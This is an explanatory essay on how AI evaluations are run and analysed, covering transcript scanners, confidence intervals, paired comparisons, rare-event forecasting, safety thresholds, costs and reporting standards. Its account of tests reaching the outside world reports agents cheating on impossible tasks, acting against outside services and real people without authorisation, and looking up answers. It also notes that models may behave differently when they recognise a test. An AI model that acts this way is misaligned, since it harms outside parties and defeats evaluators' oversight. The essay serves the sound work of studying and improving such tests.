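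How accurate a scanner must be depends on its purpose. To learn whether an agent ever deletes a database, evaluators can use a scanner that raises many false alarms, as long as it misses very little and people check each alarm. To estimate how often something happens, they have to measure both the scanner's false alarms and its misses, as with any judge.

Evaluators often validate scanners on a set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, which can make the alarms look more reliable than they are. On such a set, about 95 percent of alarms from the judge in the earlier deception example would be correct, instead of 30 percent.

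One objection to scanners is that they have the same weaknesses as the tests they check, and cost money that could pay for more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a given behaviour in a transcript is far easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely is more valuable than extra runs. They give no cost figures, but their argument is convincing for a test that nobody has yet checked, because repeating a broken test only makes the wrong answer more precise. According to UK AISI, members of the government institutes' network agree that even evaluators with few resources should do some quality assurance of this kind.

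Dubois and colleagues list as open questions how well scanners work on very long transcripts and how many human labels are enough to validate a scanner. To test the first, researchers could insert the same known event into transcripts of different lengths and count how often a scanner finds it. They could also make long transcripts easier for people to check. *Transect* (2026) turns a transcript into an account of the agent's activities, with links to the original text.

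### Tests that reached the outside world

Reading transcripts after a run is too late to prevent harm the agent does during it. In 2026 AISI misconfigured a hacking test, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and ended up acting on a service outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says there was no damage and no information leaked.

A more serious case followed in July. UK AISI's *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* reports that agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do if misused. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. AISI then published a technical report and began corrective work.

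Impossible tasks are particularly hazardous because an agent can't succeed at them legitimately. CAISI cites a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which some leading models cheated in most runs of deliberately impossible tasks. If a task's reference solution fails, the evaluator should not run an agent in the same environment with internet access.

CAISI had already tightened its own tests after finding agents that looked up answers. It now runs coding tests fully offline, and in cyber tests it lets agents use the internet only to install software packages and visit approved websites. It also plans to keep monitoring how agents try to use the internet. These changes were meant to stop cheating, but they also restrict where an agent can do harm. However, agents lose some legitimate resources, such as online documentation, so a test may understate what they could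 do with full access.

Evaluators also have to supervise the agent during the run. Dubois and colleagues note that scanners can work in real time, so an evaluator could set one to alert a person or pause the agent when the agent tries to contact an unapproved address. The network should block that address as well, because a rule in the prompt works only if the agent follows it.

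## Turning results into numbers with stated uncertainty

Suppose a model solves 62 of 100 tasks, and the tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool. Another 100 tasks from the same pool would probably give a slightly different score. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance gap between the score and the model's success rate on the whole pool. For a pass-or-fail test with success rate p and n tasks, it is

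SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

A *95 percent confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 52 to 72 percent. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh tasks, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beside every score, along with the number of questions. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software gives standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

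The interval covers only random variation in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers. It doesn't account for broken tasks, a poor scaffold, or the mistakes of a language-model judge. Judge mistakes need their own correction, although *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes running statistics on raw judge scores as normal practice.

### Comparing two models

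Now suppose a second model solves 68 of the tasks. If an evaluator has only the two totals, the standard error of the six-point difference combines both models' errors:

SE = √(4.9² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.7 points

The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −7 to +19 points, so the second model could easily be the worse one.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. Suppose both solved 57 of them and both failed 27. Only the other 16 distinguish the models: the first model alone solved 5, and the second alone solved 11. A *paired* analysis looks at the difference on each task, so a task that is easy or hard for both models adds no noise:

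SE = √(5 + 11 − 6²/100) / 100 ≈ 4.0 points

The interval narrows to between −2 and +14 points, which still includes zero. A coin tossed 16 times would split 11 to 5 or more unevenly about 21 percent of the time, so the result is not clear evidence that the second model is better.

Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require results for each task, and companies often publish only totals. Miller suggests that they also publish the correlation between the two models' task scores (0.66 in this example) so that readers can calculate the paired standard error.

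### Tasks that come in families

Benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one text or several bugs in one piece of software. If a model fails one of them, it will probably fail the others too, so each extra task in the group adds less information. Suppose the 100 tasks consist of 20 families of 5. The *intraclass correlation* ρ is 0 if results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if a model always solves all of a family or none of it. For families of m tasks,

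effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 100 tasks carry about as much information as 33 independent ones (100/3). The standard error rises from 4.9 to 8.4 points, and the interval for the first model now runs from about 46 to 78 percent.

This effect varies widely between benchmarks. Miller compared the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores with and without the adjustment. The adjusted error was three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10 percent larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

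*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of drawing problems from few sources by repeatedly drawing tests of a fixed size. On GSM-Symbolic, which creates many variants of each school mathematics problem, a small model's score typically varied by 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates and by 9.2 points when they came from 10. Bugs from the same software project are less alike than variants of the same mathematics problem. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

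A test with only one or two task families can't show how much families differ. Evaluators often estimate this by resampling whole families from their results. When Qiu tried this on SWE-bench, intervals that should have contained the true score 95 percent of the time did so 53 percent of the time with two projects and never with one. Taking ρ from other systems' published results instead raised the figure to 94 or 95 percent. Results from ten earlier systems were enough to plan a test of a typical new one. But ρ varies between systems, so evaluators should recalculate it once they have their own results. Developers of a new benchmark have no earlier results to use, so they should spread their tasks over as many families as they can.

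### More tasks or more runs

A score varies because some tasks suit the model better than others, and because the model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If the evaluator runs each task K times and averages the results,

SE² = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n

More runs reduce only the second part. Miller works through a case in which the chances of success are spread evenly across tasks, from 0 to 100 percent. A third of the variance then comes from the tasks and two-thirds from the runs. With the same split in the running example, the standard error would fall like this:

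| Runs on each of the 100 tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points |
| 2 | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| Unlimited | 2.8 points |

The first few repeat runs of each task reduce the standard error a lot, but later ones hardly reduce it at all. If more tasks are available, adding them is a better use of the money. Running 400 different tasks once each would give a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 3.4 points for running 100 tasks four times each. An evaluator who treats the 400 results from those 100 tasks as independent will wrongly report 2.4 points instead of 3.4.

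Miller advises against setting the model's *temperature* (the randomness of its outputs) to zero to remove the variation between runs, because this changes the model under test and can increase the variation that remains. In his example of a true-or-false test, the variance between questions triples. For instance, the model would now always be right on a question it used to get right 60 percent of the time, and always wrong on one it used to get right 40 percent of the time.

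Whether variance between tasks matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the American standards body that houses CAISI, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on exactly these questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all questions of the same kind. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of tasks is not a source of error, and evaluators can make the standard error as small as they like by doing more runs. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy, which is what release decisions nearly always concern.

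NIST also shows why evaluators should measure the two kinds of variance instead of guessing. A group of models averaged roughly 83 percent on two sets of puzzles, one of word problems about tables and one of logic problems. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic problems, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. An evaluator with money to spare should probably add more questions to the table set and run the logic set more times.

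### How many tasks a test needs

*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. In the running example, if the second model were truly six points better, a paired test on 100 tasks would find a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time. The observed gap would have to reach nearly 8 points to be significant, so every significant result in the second model's favour would overstate its lead.

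For a paired test with one run per task, the number of tasks needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and V is the variance of the difference on a single task. The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent. With V = 0.156, as in the example, detecting a six-point difference takes about 340 tasks. Without pairing, it takes nearly 1,000. Halving δ quadruples the number of tasks needed, and the number rises further when tasks come in families.

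Miller concludes from a similar calculation that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. This is reasonable for quizzes but usually unaffordable for agents, because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens. Repeated runs can help. In another of Miller's examples, going from one run to ten on 198 questions cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends power analysis, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. An evaluator who can afford only enough tasks to detect a 15-point difference should say so in the report, or readers will take "no significant difference" to mean that the models are equally good.

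### When the test is small

The 1.96 in these formulas comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent results approximately follow. With few results, the approximation can fail badly. If a model solves all 20 tasks in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if success were certain. If it solves 2 of 20, the interval runs from −3 to 23 percent.

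Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the problem in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by simulating tests of models with known true success rates. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation.) With 100 tasks, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer tasks they contained it less often. The usual adjustment for families of tasks also failed in small tests.

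For simple pass-or-fail tests, they recommend replacing the usual interval with one of two alternatives. The *Wilson interval*, available in standard software, never goes below 0 or above 100 percent. For 20 successes out of 20, it gives a range of 84 to 100 percent. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. After 62 successes and 38 failures, this gives a Beta(63, 39) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95 percent of that distribution.

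The Bayesian method also lets an evaluator estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. Applying the same kind of starting assumption to the 16 tasks on which the two models' results differ gives the second model about a 93 percent chance of being better by any amount. This figure describes the same data as "not statistically significant", though it sounds stronger, and it includes cases where the advantage is too small to matter.

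Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates in their simulations from the same distribution that the Bayesian calculation assumes, which somewhat favours their own method. When they varied the distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. The choice of interval hardly matters for the running example, since the Wilson interval is 52 to 71 percent, but it does matter for tests with a few dozen tasks and for scores near 0 or 100 percent, which are common in tests of dangerous capabilities.

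### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Suppose the first model solves all five tasks in one of its 20 families. Its success rate for that family could be estimated as 100 percent from those five results alone, or as 62 percent, its overall rate, without giving the family's own results any extra weight. A *hierarchical model* combines both sources of information, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. It treats the families' success rates as draws from a common distribution whose spread is estimated from the data. If ρ = 0.5, the estimate for this family is about 94 percent. If ρ = 0.1, families differ less and a perfect record on five tasks is more likely to be luck, so the estimate is about 76 percent.

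*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from AISI that fits such models to evaluation results. An evaluator can include several levels at once, such as runs within tasks, tasks within subjects, and subjects within models. Järviniemi and colleagues used the software for their study of unsanctioned behaviour.

In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning questions and 47 percent of 1,257 coding questions. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78 percent, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance at about 65 percent, midway between the two subjects, with a much wider interval. This is a better summary for someone who cares about both subjects equally. A firm that mostly does coding would need a different average, with weights it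 has to choose itself. Two subjects are also too few to show much about how performance varies between subjects, so the width of the interval depends heavily on the evaluator's assumptions.

The method is probably most useful for agents. *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's short summary of the work, describes a test on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. Models tended to solve a task either every time or never, and a statistical model that allowed for this fitted the data better than one that treated every run as independent.

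NIST tried a related method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. The method gave success rates similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals, but it required more assumptions. It also estimated how hard each question was, which can expose faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

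Luettgau and colleagues count two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unreliable because a model tested on only ten tasks could have an interval from 30 to 90 percent, and would then count as equivalent to almost any model with a precise score in that range. An equivalence test on the difference between the two scores avoids this problem.

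### When a behaviour never appears

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times and never sees it leak a password. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1 percent

When no run leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The 300 clean runs are therefore consistent with a rate as high as about 1 percent, or 10,000 leaks in a million similar uses. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, the evaluator would need about 3 million clean runs.

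The bound also depends on assumptions that tests often break:

- *The runs are independent.* If the 300 runs are really 30 scenarios with 10 runs each, and each scenario triggers the behaviour always or never, there are only 30 independent results. The limit rises to 9.5 percent.
- *The test situations are a random sample of real use.* If users bring situations that the test left out, the bound says nothing about them.
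- *The model behaves the same way in tests.* A model that recognises the test may leak passwords only elsewhere.
- *The grader catches every case.* If it catches 80 percent of them, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.25 percent.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Nobody can run most tests millions of times, so researchers have tried to estimate rare events from smaller samples. A request that usually gets a refusal may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance for each request in a test set, then extrapolates from the riskiest requests to the worst one a much larger set would contain.

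They define q(n) as the chance of harm from the worst request in a typical set of n. They assume that −log(−log q(n)) rises in a straight line with log n, and fit the line to the ten riskiest requests. For example, if the worst of 100 requests has a 0.1 percent chance of producing the harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance, the line predicts about 5 percent for the worst of 10,000 and 13 percent for the worst of 100,000.

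Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but their average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been off by much more. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but the forecasts were still too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

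The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues generated both sets with the same prompt, so their results can't show how well the method works when users ask for things the developer didn't expect.

Other methods try to make rare outputs more common in the sample and then correct for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling*, in which the evaluator draws answers from a less safe version of the model and weights each one by how much more or less likely the original model is to write it. If the less safe version writes a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. The evaluator needs the probabilities that both models assign to each answer, and a less safe version that fails in the same ways as the original.

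*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the second model. It pauses the original model partway through its answers and spends more of the budget continuing those that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

Unlike an ordinary search for failures, these methods keep track of probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that optimising for the worst case shows how a model fails but not how often. Every estimated rate, however, depends on the prompts the evaluator started from. To test the methods properly, a developer could publish a forecast before release of how often a behaviour will occur, then count how often it appears in the first million real conversations. This would work only for behaviours common enough to appear in that sample.

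### How METR estimates a time horizon

To estimate a time horizon, METR measures how long each task takes skilled people, then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. With h = 8 hours and β = 0.6, it would succeed on about 86 percent of one-hour tasks, and its horizon at 80 percent reliability would be 1.6 hours.

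The horizon estimate is fairly reliable when the tests include many tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. This is no longer true for the best models, since only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model solved 3 of those 5, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 23 to 88 percent. The estimate then depends largely on shorter tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. For example, a model that solves 80 percent of four-hour tasks has a horizon of about 20 hours if β is 0.6 and about 12 hours if β is 0.9.

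Changes to the statistical analysis can alter the estimates even when the results stay the same. In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. That change is small compared with the uncertainty for a single model, such as the wide interval for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an error that affects all recent models in the same direction doesn't average out, so it can distort the trend. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and more runs of those tasks would help only a little. It needs more long tasks, which are expensive because skilled people have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

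### Comparing a score with a safety threshold

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 65 percent of tasks like those in the running example. The first model's score of 62 percent would exempt it, but its interval extends to about 71 percent. A model with a true rate of 70 percent would score below 65 percent on such a test about 12 percent of the time, and one with a true rate exactly at the threshold would do so nearly half the time. Luettgau and colleagues make a similar point about a threshold of 25 percent, noting that few people would call a score of 24.9 percent harmless and one of 25.1 percent risky.

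An interval doesn't settle the matter, because the company still has to decide what happens when the threshold lies inside it. With 100 independent tasks and a 5 percent error rate in one direction, the possible rules lead to very different results:

| The company adds safeguards | Scores out of 100 that trigger them |
|---|---|
| unless the test shows that the true rate is below 65 percent | 57 or more |
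| if the score is at least 65 percent | 65 or more |
| only if the test shows that the true rate is above 65 percent | 74 or more |

A score of 62 percent triggers the safeguards under only the strictest of the three rules. That rule is the right one when missing a dangerous model would be much worse than restricting a harmless one. It also gives developers a reason to run better tests, since uncertainty counts against them. With 1,000 tasks, the same score would be low enough to clear the model.

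Under this rule, a 100-task test would clear a model with a true rate of 62 percent only about 13 percent of the time, even though that model is below the threshold. If the company cannot afford a larger test, it may reasonably accept a higher error rate, as long as it chooses that rate before it sees the score.

Before the test, the company should therefore write down:

- which population of tasks the threshold refers to, and how it will sample from it;
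- the number of tasks and runs, and the method for calculating the interval;
- which error it is more worried about, and how often it will accept that error;
- how it will combine several tests, since a model near the threshold has more chances to pass if one favourable result is enough;
- what it will do if the result is inconclusive.

Fixing the number of tasks in advance matters because a company that keeps adding tasks and stops as soon as the result looks favourable will clear dangerous models at a higher rate than its stated error rate. If it wants to check the results along the way, it needs a stricter limit at each check, and the written rule should include those limits.

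## Sharing tests, software and results

Even if a company sets its rule before the test and reports an honest interval, outsiders may be unable to check whether the score is right. To do that, they need the software, the test itself, money to rerun it, and a report detailed enough to follow. The software is the easiest to get because much of it is free.

### What the free tools do

Inspect, from the UK's AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are programs for running evaluations. They send tasks to a model, handle errors and log the results. Both include many public benchmarks, so an evaluator can run a well-known test without rebuilding it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends such software because it reduces the risk that evaluators will introduce mistakes of their own and makes tests easier for others to repeat.

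Users still do most of the work described in the earlier sections. They have to decide whether an installed benchmark measures the right thing, choose the prompts, settings and number of runs, compare the grader's verdicts with human ones, and read the transcripts. Any faults in the benchmark also remain after installation.

Testing agents takes more software and computing power than testing chatbots. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, which combines free software for running agents on nine benchmarks with a public ranking. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, and running the tasks one after another could take weeks. HAL cuts both to hours, partly by running tasks on hundreds of rented machines at once. The team had to fix bugs in the free packages HAL relies on. OpenAI broke several scaffolds by removing a setting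 from two of its models, and some providers swapped the model behind an unchanged name without telling anyone. A small group that downloads HAL benefits from past fixes, but it has to make any new ones itself and rent its own machines.

Docent uses language models to search transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues used it on four of the benchmarks and found agents that looked up the answers on the website Hugging Face, and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also discovered that one scaffold for τ-bench, the customer-service test, contained benchmark tasks among its worked examples. They withdrew those results after having already paid for the runs. Docent makes searching much faster, but as with any scanner, the user still has to know what to search for and check what it finds.

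### Faults in shared software

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited HAL and the leaderboard of τ²-bench, a related benchmark. The audit took a few days, used only public files and required no new runs. It found several faults that had produced believable but wrong numbers.

The most striking fault affected HAL's general-purpose agent. On 41 airline tasks that use the booking database, it scored 13 points below an agent built for the test. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in certain ways, such as with a stop signal from the simulated customer. The general agent often sent a closing message and quit, so the grader scored only 51 percent of its attempts, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded attempts by the benchmark's rule, the general agent's success rate rose from 30 to 43 percent and the gap disappeared.

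Some of that gain reflects lenient scoring, because most of it came from tasks that require no change to the database, which an agent can pass on this benchmark by doing nothing. On tasks that do require a change, the rate rose from 28 to 33 percent, and in every newly passed case the agent had made the required change.

HAL's transcripts had a fault too. The grader replayed the reference solution to work out the correct final state of the database, and HAL saved those steps as if the agent had taken them. Liu found such steps in 68 percent of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed a complete correct solution, so a careful reader would have credited the agent with the grader's work.

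On τ²-bench, the command for regrading old runs misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without an error message. HAL's maintainers confirmed three faults in their own system within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but it still shows the old numbers. Faults in shared software affect everyone who uses it, but an outsider could find these only because both projects publish their logs.

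### What a test costs

HAL's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, but testing an agent on a single benchmark can cost far more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) lists HAL's costs for each benchmark. Testing one agent on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost $163 at the median and $1,600 at most. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, the most expensive agent cost $2,829. Testing one agent on all seven benchmarks cost roughly $800 at the median.

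These figures are probably too high. Liu found that HAL had counted some model calls twice, which doubled the recorded cost of 70 out of 134 runs. If the $40,000 comes from the same records, the true total could be as low as about $20,000. But HAL also ran most tests only once per agent, and running each task several times would cost several times more.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the cost of running a benchmark on whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They looked at a set of science questions, a mathematics competition and SWE-bench Verified, and calculated cost by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market. Each trend rests on only five to seven record-holding models, so the range is very uncertain.

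Over the same period, the price of reaching any *fixed* score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Both trends can hold because new records take more tokens. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a new record takes a hundred times as many, the record costs ten times more. Studying last year's abilities therefore gets cheaper each year, while testing the newest model gets more expensive for outside evaluators. Gundlach and colleagues worry that independent testing will shift to private firms, which can afford it but publish only part of what they learn. Their data leave out newer agent benchmarks, which they expect to be even harder for academics to afford.

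Expert labour can cost more than computing. For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems, for a total of at least 828 reviews. Assuming each review took an hour and cost $100, the total would be about $83,000, twice HAL's reported spending on all its runs. Human baselines are expensive too, since paying three people the same rate to attempt one 16-hour task would cost $4,800.

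Tests also need maintenance after release, because websites change and the tasks become too easy for newer models. Kapoor and colleagues planned in October 2025 to maintain and extend HAL for two years. According to Liu, the project's code repository was already archived by July 2026, although the maintainers still answered reports of faults that autumn. Funders of a new benchmark should probably set aside money for its upkeep.

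### Running fewer tasks

Ndzomga proposes saving money by testing new agents only on tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved. Tasks of middling difficulty are the most useful for telling which agents are better. If 20 agents have taken a test, a task that 10 of them solved separates 100 pairs of agents, because each of the 10 that solved it did better than each of the 10 that failed. A task that only one agent solved separates 19 pairs.

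On seven benchmarks, this rule removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks and kept the agents in nearly the same order. The rank correlation with the full test averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87 in the main comparison. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the selected tasks also count towards the full score. On Terminal-Bench, which had by far the most agents, random subsets of the same size did just as well on average. The rule beat random selection mainly on benchmarks with fewer agents, where some random subsets gave a badly wrong order.

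The actual scores were much harder to predict. When Ndzomga predicted full scores for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, even the best selection method for each benchmark explained only 65 percent of the variation on average. On one web-browsing benchmark, the predictions were worse than assuming every agent got the average score.

This is a serious limitation for safety decisions, which usually compare a score with a threshold. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability. The method also drops the hardest tasks, where a jump in ability would show most clearly. Someone who needs the score itself should take a random subset instead, because its average is an unbiased, though less precise, estimate of the full score. In the last section's example, cutting 100 tasks to 50 would raise the standard error from 4.9 to 6.9 points.

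Ndzomga's rule doesn't work on a new test, because it requires full results from at least five to ten agents, and about fifteen for a stable selection. The rule also fails when too few tasks are of medium difficulty. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, only 4 of 65 tasks qualified.

### Starting with the cheap test

Evaluators can also save money by running a cheap test first and an expensive one only if the result is worrying. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*. The Network refers evaluators with tight budgets to this article, although it is about how much testing European regulators may demand from companies. EU law requires such demands to be *suitable* (the test gives real information about the risk), *necessary* (no cheaper test is equally informative) and *balanced*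 (the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit).

They illustrate the idea with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

| Test | What the model faces | Cost | What a result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Code segments with flaws that researchers planted | Low | Failure is informative, success is only a weak warning |
| BountyBench | Conditions closer to an expert's work, with a wider range of tasks | Higher, with several systems to set up | Shows at which stage the model fails |
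| CyberGym | More flaws, and more varied ones, from discovery to attack | Apparently the highest | The most precise and realistic of the three |

A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval unless there are signs of higher risk. If a screening test costs $200, a full test costs $10,000, and seven out of ten models clearly fail the screening, then screening all ten and fully testing the other three costs $32,000. Fully testing all ten would cost $100,000.

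The screening is only safe if a model that fails it would also fail the harder test. That is plausible when the easy version gives the model extra help, but a poor setup can make a capable model fail an easy test too, as OpenAI found with two settings on ARC-AGI-3. So evaluators shouldn't cut back on elicitation during screening. They could also run the full test on a few randomly chosen models that failed the screening, to see how often it misses a model that can pass.

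There is no agreed measure yet of how informative a test is, and Mougan and colleagues say that developing one requires more research. They ask designers of new tests to publish each test's cost and effectiveness alongside those of competing tests. The Network does not say what outside evaluators should cut first when money is short.

### Publishing a test or keeping it private

Publishing a test lets others find its faults, reuse it and repeat the results. But the questions can then get into training data, and tests in biology and hacking can also spread dangerous information. A question about a failed laboratory procedure may contain useful detail, and a good answer will. The transcript of a successful attack may be more dangerous than the task because it shows every step. UK AISI reports that the government institutes haven't settled what evaluators should share, though the conflict between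 openness and safety is milder for tests of harmless abilities.

There are several compromises, and they differ in who can check what:

| Arrangement | Who can check the questions and answers | Who can rerun the test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public test | Anyone | Anyone who can pay | Contamination, and possibly dangerous detail |
| Public test with a held-out portion | Anyone for the public part, the test's author for the rest | The same | The held-out portion may be too small |
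| Private test | The author | The author | Outsiders can't find the faults |
| Trusted custodian | The custodian and any reviewers it admits | The custodian | Everyone else has to trust the custodian |
| Published summary | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | Readers see only a description |

A *held-out portion* lets evaluators check for contamination, because a model that memorised the public questions should do worse on the others. But the comparison needs many questions. If a model scores 80 percent on 300 public questions and 70 percent on 100 held-out ones, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 20 points, so even a ten-point gap is barely distinguishable from chance. The author also has to assign questions to the two parts at random, or a gap could mean that one part is harder.

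A private test can still contain errors. Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath private, and its review found errors in 42 percent of the problems. Privacy is also incomplete in practice, because an evaluator who tests a company's model usually sends the questions to that company's servers. The Network notes that providers differ in how they retain data, so evaluators should find out beforehand what the provider will do with the questions.

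A *trusted custodian*, such as a government institute or a university laboratory with good security, could hold a dangerous test, run it on many companies' models and let vetted experts inspect it. This seems the best arrangement for biology, because experts could check the questions without the public seeing them and every company would face the same test. But a mistake by the custodian would affect every result, so a second group should review the questions and regrade a sample of the answers. The EU's AI Office already has a similar but smaller role, because it can receive unpublished test data and code.

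Published summaries are the weakest option, but adding a single example can improve them a lot. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that readers can't tell whether the questions ask for simple facts or for planning and reasoning. One sample question, with any sensitive details removed, would show which, and the other 32 could stay private.

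Evaluators have to make the same decisions about logs. HAL encrypts its transcripts but publishes the script that decrypts them. The encryption presumably keeps the plain text away from programs that collect training data, but it wouldn't protect dangerous content, because anyone can run the script. For dangerous tests, an evaluator could publish the score and token count for each task and give the full transcripts only to reviewers.

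### What a report should contain

To judge an evaluation, a reader needs to know what the evaluators did and why they think it supports their conclusion. Another team that wants to repeat the evaluation also needs the tasks, prompts and code.

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and it is mainly an aid to judging. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), both as a checklist for companies and as a tool for assessing their reports. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

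- *Threat relevance*: which danger the test concerns, what score would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and a sample question with an answer.
- *Test construction and grading*: the number and type of questions, where the grading rules came from, and how well graders agree with each other or with people.
- *Elicitation*: the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to bring out its best performance.
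- *Performance*: typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- *Baseline*: how people did and who they were, or another point of comparison.
- *Interpretation*: what the company concludes, what evidence would have changed its mind, how much time it had before release, and any notable disagreements.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently and all three then settled the disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. For 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report met the criterion fully or in part. But even the best-documented test in the o3 report met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria, fully or in part, and the best in the Opus 4 report met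 11 of 23. No test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

None of the reports included a sample question, described elicitation in full, or specified what result would have refuted the company's conclusion. Without a full description of elicitation, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or a poor setup.

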